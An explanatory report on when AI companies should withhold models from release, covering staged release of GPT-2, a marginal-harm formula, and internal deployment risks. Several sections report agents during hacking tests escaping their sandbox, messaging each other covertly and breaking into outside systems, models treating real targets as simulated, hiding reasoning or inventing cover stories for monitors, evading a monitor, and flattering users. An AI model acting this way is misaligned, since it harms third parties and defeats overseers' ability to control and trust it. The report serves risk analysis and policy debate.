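# Withholding AI models from release as a safety measure: what it prevents, what it costs and when it is justified

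## What it means to withhold a model from release

Withholding an AI model means deciding, once it exists, not to give it to outsiders, whether for a set time, until it meets some condition, or permanently. Companies consider this when they suspect that a model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, or when they do not trust the model to behave as they intend. These are general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading one from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. A company deciding whether to withhold such a model must therefore weigh a large investment against a harm that has not yet happened.

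### From training to release

Developers first pre-train a model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through it and adjust its weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine what output it gives for a given input. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, alternating between refining and testing until it performs as they want. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computers can then run the model.

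Developers test models for dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. Before release, they add safeguards that limit what people can do with the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, using filters to catch misuse, and checking who holds an account. Some tests deliberately leave these safeguards out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes one model and its test results, includes analyses of a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, so that testers can see what the model is able to do without them.

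A model withheld from release may already be in use inside the company that developed it. Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, whether or not outsiders can use it too. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Staff often work with the unrestricted version, and they may give it permissions that customers' versions lack. For example, an internal research system might run code on the company's servers and change its production systems, which a chatbot for outside users cannot do, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

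Releasing a model means making the trained model available to people outside the company, which can be done to different degrees. Under restricted access, only users the company has chosen and vetted can use the model. Under general release, any paying customer or member of the public can use it, usually through an app or a programming interface, while the weights (the model's parameters) stay on computers the company controls. An open-weights release goes furthest, because the company publishes the weights for download. These kinds of release differ most in how far the company can later withdraw access.

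| Step | Who can use the model | What the company can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The company's own staff and systems | All access, at any time |
| Restricted access | Chosen, vetted users | Access, user by user |
| General release of a hosted model | Any paying customer or member of the public | Access, and the model's behaviour, since a fix reaches every user |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads a copy | Nothing that people have already downloaded |

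A hosted model's abilities can remain available after its owner switches it off. Outsiders can collect its answers and train a smaller model to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues say this technique, called distillation, can spread advanced abilities even from closed models. Weights also leak. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights afterwards. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights were out 12 days after the hosted version appeared.

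Releasing open weights is all or nothing. Download sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but a motivated person will find a copy that someone else has stored. Downloaders can also remove the safeguards with a little more training. For that reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers judge a model by what it can do after someone has removed its protections. The difference between the protected and unprotected model grows with the model's size, so developers have to consider it before training begins.

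### Gates, and four decisions that go by the same name

A deployment gate is a point at which a company may not release a model unless the model meets stated conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in conventional risk management, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then measures the risk, and then compares the two to decide whether to deploy. Setting the criteria first matters because a company that writes them after seeing the finished model, and perhaps after promising it to customers, can fit them to the result. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, recommends testable release criteria and withholding any model that cannot meet them.

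Many companies base release decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company's safety policy requires stronger protections or no release. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns a model that could speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. A company may still be able to release a model that crosses a threshold, but ordinary protections no longer suffice, and the company must show that it has better ones.

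News reports use words like "pause" and "hold back" for at least four different decisions.

If a developer delays training a model, nobody can misuse it, steal it or use it inside the company, because it does not exist yet. In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced his company to pause training too.

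A company that delays release already has the model and may use it internally every day, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The delay gives the company time to test the model and improve its safeguards, and it may give people outside time to prepare if they know what is coming. It only postpones the harm that release would cause, unless someone uses the time to reduce that harm.

A company can release a model to a few chosen users while everyone else waits, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners working on cyber defence. The company keeps some of the benefit of a general release and takes on some of the risk.

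A developer can withhold a model permanently, giving outsiders no access at any point. Bengio and colleagues give Google's Flamingo, which no outside user could interact with, as their example of a fully closed model. Companies can have reasons other than caution for never releasing a model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to keep more of their best systems to themselves for competitive gain, because a model that automates AI research may be worth more used internally than sold. The fact that a model is unreleased is therefore poor evidence on its own that its owner is being careful.

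### The trade-off in its simplest form

A company that withholds a model from release prevents any harm the release would have done, but it also gives up the sales. The simplest rule is to withhold the model when the harm the company expects from a release is greater than the release's value to the company and to users.

The rule assumes that withholding a model eliminates its risk and forfeits its full value, and both assumptions need testing. A withheld model can still do damage inside the company, a thief can steal its weights, and a rival can release something similar. If *R* is the harm that happens anyway, withholding prevents only *H − R*. Some value also survives, because the company's older models go on selling, its staff can use the new one, and a delayed product may still find buyers. If *K* is the value that survives, withholding loses only *V − K*. The revised rule is to withhold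 the model when *H − R* is greater than *V − K*.

A large *R* weakens the case for withholding and a large *K* strengthens it, so dropping only one of the two assumptions will bias the answer. Companies do bear the cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has at many points given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission.

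### GPT-2, 2019

The first well-known case of withholding was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. GPT-2 was weak by present standards, but it could continue a given opening for a page or so in plausible prose, and on familiar subjects about half of its attempts were reasonable. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse and fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing.

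OpenAI therefore kept back the full model, the training data and the training code, and published only a version with 117 million parameters (it later gave the count as 124 million). It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the matter.

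That August, MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers thought withholding GPT-2 was a smart precaution, while others thought it was a publicity stunt. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) found that academic specialists in language processing were largely hostile to the decision. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could have no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

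OpenAI did not turn its refusal into what it called a staged release until May. This meant publishing a family of models gradually, with time after each one to study its effects. That month it published a version with 345 million parameters (later given as 355 million) and shared the larger ones with selected partners. A version with 774 million followed in August, and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account of the episode, describes the intervals as time to weigh risks and benefits while model size increased.

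The partners found reasons for concern. Researchers at Cornell University reported that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector recognised the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on a detector alone.

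OpenAI still released the full model, for reasons that are familiar today. One was that the full model added little to what was already public. Readers rated its output 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the previous release. This is an early example of reasoning from marginal harm, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do. A known weakness of this reasoning is that a series of small steps can add up to a large one, and the model published in May had scored 6.07. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

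By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example and held back their own larger models. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible, and expected staged release, combined with sharing among partners, to become a foundation of responsible publication.

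The episode supports weaker conclusions than either side has wanted to draw from it. The absence of visible misuse is equally consistent with the precaution having worked and with the danger having been small to begin with. The case also did not test the financial cost of withholding, since OpenAI was giving the weights away and lost no sales by waiting; researchers and hobbyists bore the delay. OpenAI could have cancelled the next stage if something had gone wrong, but it could not have undone the previous one, because every stage put weights on the internet. It published no further open-weight language models until August 2025. By then concern had shifted away from convincing text. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

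### The questions, in order

A company with a finished model has to answer some questions before others. It needs to know whether the release would cause a harm before it can weigh that harm, and what full and partial release would each prevent before it can choose between them.

1. Which harms depend on outsiders having the model, and which remain while it stays inside the company?
2. How much harm would a release add to what people can already do with the models and tools they have?
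3. What would withholding cost the company and the people who would have used the model, once the company has counted what its existing models go on earning?
4. Is the harm prevented worth that cost, given how uncertain both figures are?
5. What will rivals do in the meantime? Withholding delays only those who have no other route to a similar ability, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues, and they may not be the people the company is worried about.
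6. Would releasing the model to some users, or releasing a limited version, do better than a plain yes or no?
7. What conditions must the model meet to pass the gate, who judges whether it has met them, and what happens if it never does?

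## Which risks withholding removes and which remain

Withholding a model prevents harms that require an outside user. It does not prevent harms that arise from the company's own handling of the model, several of which became public in 2026.

A powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it while it is still inside the company that developed it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, criticised safety policies built around testing a model shortly before release. Such testing suits cars and children's toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where researchers must take strong security measures long before deployment.

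### Misuse and accidents by outside users

Withholding a model prevents almost all misuse by customers, because people without access cannot ask it to write malware or explain how to make a weapon. METR accepts that checks before release can prevent many harms of this kind, including cybercrime by outside users and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

Withholding a model also prevents most accidents among users. For example, a coding assistant can't delete a business's files if the business can't buy it. But the developer's own employees still use the model, and the same accident can happen to them. Stix and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, point out that a company has less incentive to make an internal model safe and reliable, because its reputation with customers does not depend on that model.

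All this assumes that only people the company has chosen can use the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and the group was still using the model weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. This is mainly evidence against restricted access, but contractors and testing partners also handle models that no customer can use.

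### The company's own use

Withholding a model from release leaves the risks of internal use in place. Stix and colleagues expected internal models to have less testing and fewer safeguards than the models customers get. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff have a reason to do without them. A model that helps to build its successor may need access to the company's chips, data and code, and without firm limits it might be able to change the systems meant to oversee it. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that some of this was speculation, since companies had published very little about how they used models internally.

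Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used and monitored them, for an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to detect and shut down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

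Employees can also be a danger. METR warned that staff might misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. Stix and colleagues describe an employee who secretly alters the training of the next model so that it and its descendants stay loyal to that employee. Neither paper gives an actual case. Testing before release would not prevent such misuse if staff had already been using the model for months.

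### Tests that reach real systems

A company has to test a model to know whether it is safe to release, and testing its hacking ability means telling it to break into something. These tests usually run with some safeguards switched off, so the most dangerous version of a model may be running before the company decides whether to release the model.

In July 2026, during tests of this kind, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model the company kept for internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, played a smaller part.

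The agents had to find and exploit flaws in software. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

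The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

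OpenAI had chances to stop this earlier. One of its teams noticed some of the behaviour in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

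In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the model mainly responsible for the attack a "pre-release" model. A week later, OpenAI said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated and encrypted. The attack therefore happened even though OpenAI had in effect already decided to withhold the model permanently.

Customers' versions of the models had protections that the test versions lacked. OpenAI later found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when run with the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. The monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused part of its training, and began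 requiring such monitoring for tests of its most capable models that use tools.

The news led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and disclosed it in September. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

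| Model | Status | What happened to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Early version, from before training was complete | The model broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Production model | It attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Production model | It published malicious code that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |
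| Internal research model | Unreleased | It broke into a company's application, and stopped once it recognised that the target was real |

All four incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a failure to make the model behave as intended). By September, it had concluded that the models were misaligned. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In one experiment, researchers showed Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the surrounding context, and it classified 79 percent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly identified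 evidence of real systems about 1 percent of the time.

These cases are weak evidence of how often an internal assistant misbehaves in daily work, because the companies had told the models to attack something and had removed safeguards that would probably have stopped them. Anthropic found no attempted concealment or coordination between agents, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar severity. Better isolation and monitoring should prevent many repeats. But Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and one of its newer types of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated.

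Outside testers face the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Delaying a release to allow more testing of this kind also creates more opportunities for such accidents.

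### Theft of the weights

Withholding a model gives others fewer ways to obtain its abilities. Outsiders cannot distil it without being able to use it, and they are less likely to try to steal it if they do not know it exists. METR acknowledges that secrecy provides some protection of this kind.

A withheld model's weights still exist, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's account checks or filters. For this reason, METR argues that training is much harder to reverse than release. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by switching off their access, but thieves can still steal the weights even after the company stops using the model internally. METR therefore recommends that companies secure their existing weights before they develop more powerful models.

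A model that seems too dangerous to release is also likely to be worth stealing. Stix and colleagues list foreign governments, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held model weights. It also had to prepare for its own models breaking out of its systems. Neither METR nor Anthropic describes a theft of a withheld model's weights, so anyone estimating this risk has to rely on judgement about the company's security.

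### Using the model to build stronger ones

Withholding a model from customers does not stop a company from using it for AI research. Stix and colleagues think this might take a company from hundreds of human researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They worry most about a model that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a model did much of the work on its successor, it could pursue those goals with the access and resources it was given for the work, and staff might not find out.

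In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He worried that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. A company could even speed this process up by withholding a model and giving its own researchers the computing power that customers would have used.

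Amodei also used the Hugging Face incident to argue that the danger would grow. He accepted that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei heads a competing company, and his forecast depends on companies' defences failing to keep up. If he is right, the harm that withholding doesn't prevent could become very large.

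### Should companies restrict development instead?

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that by November 2026 many employees at the two companies no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. The sources described these models as far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had reportedly hidden their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them.

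Some staff thought researchers could solve the problem. Others discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills's sources are anonymous, and she does not say what share of employees agree with them. Her report is therefore stronger evidence of a serious dispute inside the companies than of what the models can do.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that Anthropic had already delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

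Reserving a model for internal use solves only part of the problem if the model is unsafe even inside the company. This is the main argument for restricting development rather than deployment. The danger can begin before the model is finished. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during training, in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Once the weights exist, someone can steal them. Tests at release come too late to prevent either problem, and they can miss dangerous behaviour. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cites the weaknesses of such testing when it argues that policymakers should explore regulation before development begins. METR recommends that companies forecast a planned model's abilities and not develop it if their protections could not handle them.

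Supporters of this view disagree about how far to go. Amodei wants companies to improve models more slowly, which he says does not mean halting training. Some campaigners want a worldwide restriction on developing powerful AI, because they expect competing companies and countries to cut corners wherever development continues.

People who would concentrate on release can reply that it increases the number of users and attackers. An internal model runs in one organisation, which can monitor it and shut it down, as OpenAI did with its prototype. A released model reaches people who want to do harm and can keep trying until they get past the safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, whereas a criminal with the same abilities would have been trying to steal or destroy. OpenAI warned that as comparable abilities spread, others may use them deliberately, in attacks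 that are faster, larger and better coordinated than human ones.

That reply is strongest for dangers that depend on human intent. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, withholding it removes most of the risk by limiting how many people have access, as long as nobody steals the weights. The reply is weaker for harm that a model might do unprompted. The Hugging Face attack needed no malicious user, and withholding would do little to prevent a worse one. A company that withholds a model because it might cause harm unprompted also needs to limit how its own staff use it, and may have to question whether it should continue training the model's successor.

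### What secrecy can make worse

Withholding can also reduce the outside scrutiny that helps companies find and fix problems. When a released product fails, people notice and complain, and companies often improve it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that outsiders get no such signals from internal use. Most legal obligations also begin only when a company releases a system. An unreleased model may therefore get the least outside attention when its developers know least about its risks.

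Independent reviewers can make up for some of this, but they have depended on the companies' cooperation. In its pilot study of four companies, METR let each company withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. The companies could also remove private details from the published report. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also says its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and its partner Redwood Research had three people at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI could again redact private information. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

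Even willing reviewers may lack the resources. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators were struggling with the pace of development and the soaring cost of the computing power they need.

Withholding also widens the gap between what insiders can do and what everyone else knows about. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The public heard about that result, but Stix and colleagues are concerned about companies that say nothing. A company whose internal models kept improving one another could gain economic and political power before governments realised they needed to respond.

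People may also fail to protect themselves against AI abilities they have not heard of. METR gives the example of image generators that can produce a convincing photograph of any scene. People who do not know that such tools exist are easier to fool because they have less reason to be suspicious of pictures. After the attack on Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued in OpenAI's announcement that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety and that every defender needs broad access to AI. He has an interest in that conclusion because his business depends on people sharing models openly, but his staff did use open-source models to investigate the attack.

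A company can tell the public what a model can do without releasing it. METR recommends disclosing dangerous abilities, and the company's plans for managing them, even for models that outsiders cannot use. It compares this to how security researchers report software flaws, since they may wait before publishing the details. Disclosure gives governments and potential victims a chance to prepare, but thieves also learn which company has a model worth stealing.

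## Estimating the harm a release would cause

A company estimates the marginal harm of a release by comparing the harm it expects if it releases the model with the harm it expects if it does not. The figures will be rough, but writing them down shows which guesses the decision depends on.

### Building the estimate

The company starts by listing harm scenarios, each specific enough to have a probability. "A criminal gang uses the model to break into a hospital's network and demands a ransom" is more useful than "cyber risk", because someone can look up how often this happens now and ask how much the model would help. The list should cover deliberate misuse, accidents in ordinary use and harm that the model might do unprompted, because any scenario left out counts as zero harm in the estimate. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Methods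 for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on the tools and software that people connect to it.

For each scenario, the company then multiplies the added frequency of the harm by its severity, and adjusts for safeguards and time:

*M* = Σ (*a* − *b*) × *s* × *T* × *L*

The sign Σ means that the company does this for every scenario and adds up the results.

- *M* is the marginal harm of the release. It is an estimate of *H − R*, the harm that withholding would prevent.
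- *a* is how many times a year the harm would happen if the company released the model with no safeguards. For a rare event, this is almost the same as the probability that it happens in a given year.
- *b* is how many times a year the harm would happen if the company withheld the model, given the models and tools that people already have.
- *s* is the share of the added harm that gets past the safeguards, from 0 to 1. For open weights it is close to 1, because downloaders can remove the protections.
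- *T* is the number of years for which the release makes a difference. It ends when an equivalent model becomes available elsewhere or when the company notices the harm and withdraws the model, whichever comes first. For open weights, only an equivalent model ends it.
- *L* is the average loss each time the harm happens, in money or in lives.

Suppose a company's safeguards stop 80 percent of the added harm (*s* = 0.2) and a rival will offer an equivalent model in six months (*T* = 0.5). All figures in this example are invented.

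| Scenario | Times a year if released without safeguards (*a*) | Times a year if withheld (*b*) | Loss each time (*L*) | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransom attack on a medium-sized firm | 60 | 40 | $5 million | $10 million |
| Attack that shuts down a regional power company | 0.05 | 0.03 | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Pandemic from an engineered virus | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

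The marginal harm comes to $114 million. If the company had forgotten to subtract *b*, it would have attributed $30 million of ransom attacks to the release instead of $10 million, even though most of those attacks would have happened anyway.

For some scenarios, *a* − *b* may be negative, because defenders use models too. If a release helps software makers fix flaws faster than criminals can exploit them, it reduces the number of attacks. The formula assumes that a delay has no effect after *T* has passed. If people use the delay to repair their systems, withholding prevents more harm than the formula shows.

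### Where the numbers come from, and how they mislead

Estimates of *a* usually begin with capability tests, in which testers give a model tasks such as finding a flaw in a program and count how many it completes. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The success rate rose from 14 percent for Sol to 63 percent for Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class.

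These results show that the newer model is better at hacking, but not how many more attacks its release would cause. An attack also requires a person who wants to carry it out, can get access to the model and picks a vulnerable target. The number of attacks could stay the same even if the test score doubled, but it could rise a lot after a small improvement that let the model complete a whole attack without expert help.

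Test results also go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the longest security tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time human experts need for them. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that newer models had exceeded that trend.

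Researchers use uplift studies to measure how much a model helps a person, which testing the model alone does not show. These studies give one group the model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare their work. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the steps in making a biological weapon. Participants with access to GPT-4 scored higher on accuracy, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

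Uplift studies come closer than capability tests to measuring *a* − *b*, because they include a group without the model. But they may overstate the danger, because writing a good plan is much easier than building a working weapon. They may also understate it, because volunteers give up sooner than a determined group with months to spend. The studies are also slow, so their results may apply to outdated models. GPT-4, for example, is now many generations old.

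To estimate *s*, companies use red-teaming, in which people try to break a model's safeguards before criminals do. OpenAI guards against hacking with refusal training and misuse filters, and later detects and disrupts attackers. Companies can easily overestimate how much such layers help. If each of three layers independently stops 90 percent of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 gets through, but if the attempts that beat one layer beat all three, one in ten does. Red-teamers who find a trick that defeats every layer have proved that the safeguards are weak, but if they find nothing, they may only have run out of time. Attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale, and one of them can publish a method for the rest to copy.

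Incident records help with *b* and can be used to check earlier forecasts, but they lag behind events, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates in September, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported a warning from the NCSC's chief executive in early November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Experts had still seen no matching increase in attackers exploiting flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, so a company that had taken the September record as evidence of safety would have been wrong within weeks.

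Some tests measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. These tests are less reliable when the model can detect them, because it may behave better than it would with customers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that this model showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The model might be more careful outside a simulation. But Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while treating them as simulated, so a company can't assume that a model will distinguish real systems from simulated ones.

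Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters less when it succeeds at a hard task, because it cannot fake an ability it lacks. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may be incapable or holding back, or the testers may have given it too little time or poor instructions.

### AISI's tests of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, AISI published some of the best evidence so far on how well models can attack a defended network. It had built Zero Energy, the simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a way into a network by itself when nobody has deliberately left one open. In its earlier simulations, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find.

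AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The models worked without human help or internet access, and AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies for customers.

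| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulations. Progress had been rapid since April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's easier network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts.

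The marginal harm of releasing GPT-6.2 Astra depends heavily on which model the company compares it with. GPT-6.2 Astra appears to add a new ability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July and which failed every time. It added only speed and a lower price over GPT-6 Astra. As with GPT-2's staged release, a series of small improvements can add up to a large one.

Because the safeguards were off, the results show what people could do if they stole the model or got past all its protections. They are evidence for *a* but not for *s*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public use. OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted more help with security work. Estimating the harm from that release would also require knowing how often attackers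 get past those measures.

Even as evidence for *a*, the test has some faults that make the models look more dangerous than they are. Nobody monitored the network or responded to intruders, so the models did not have to avoid detection. A setup mistake also gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as attackers who already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

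AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or instructions might get more out of the models. That is true for simulations like this one, but real attacks could fail more often because real companies may have staff who notice them.

A typical success cost $168, so an attacker could afford to try hundreds of networks, and the expense would deter almost nobody. If the safeguards failed, the number of attacks would depend mainly on how many people wanted to carry them out and how well their targets could respond. AISI did not design its test to measure either.

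### Releases that went wrong, and what withdrawal could repair

Withdrawing a hosted model prevents further harm from it but does not undo the harm it has already caused. A harm is therefore reversible only if it stops when the company withdraws the model and the people affected can recover. Victims may get stolen money back, but no one can undo a death or the publication of a secret.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the older version back by the next day and that paying users would get it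 within hours.

The withdrawal was about as fast as one can be, with a *T* of roughly four days. For most people, the harm probably ended when OpenAI restored the older version. Anyone who had quit a job or stopped taking medicine because the model encouraged it may have lost more, and restoring the older version could not repair that.

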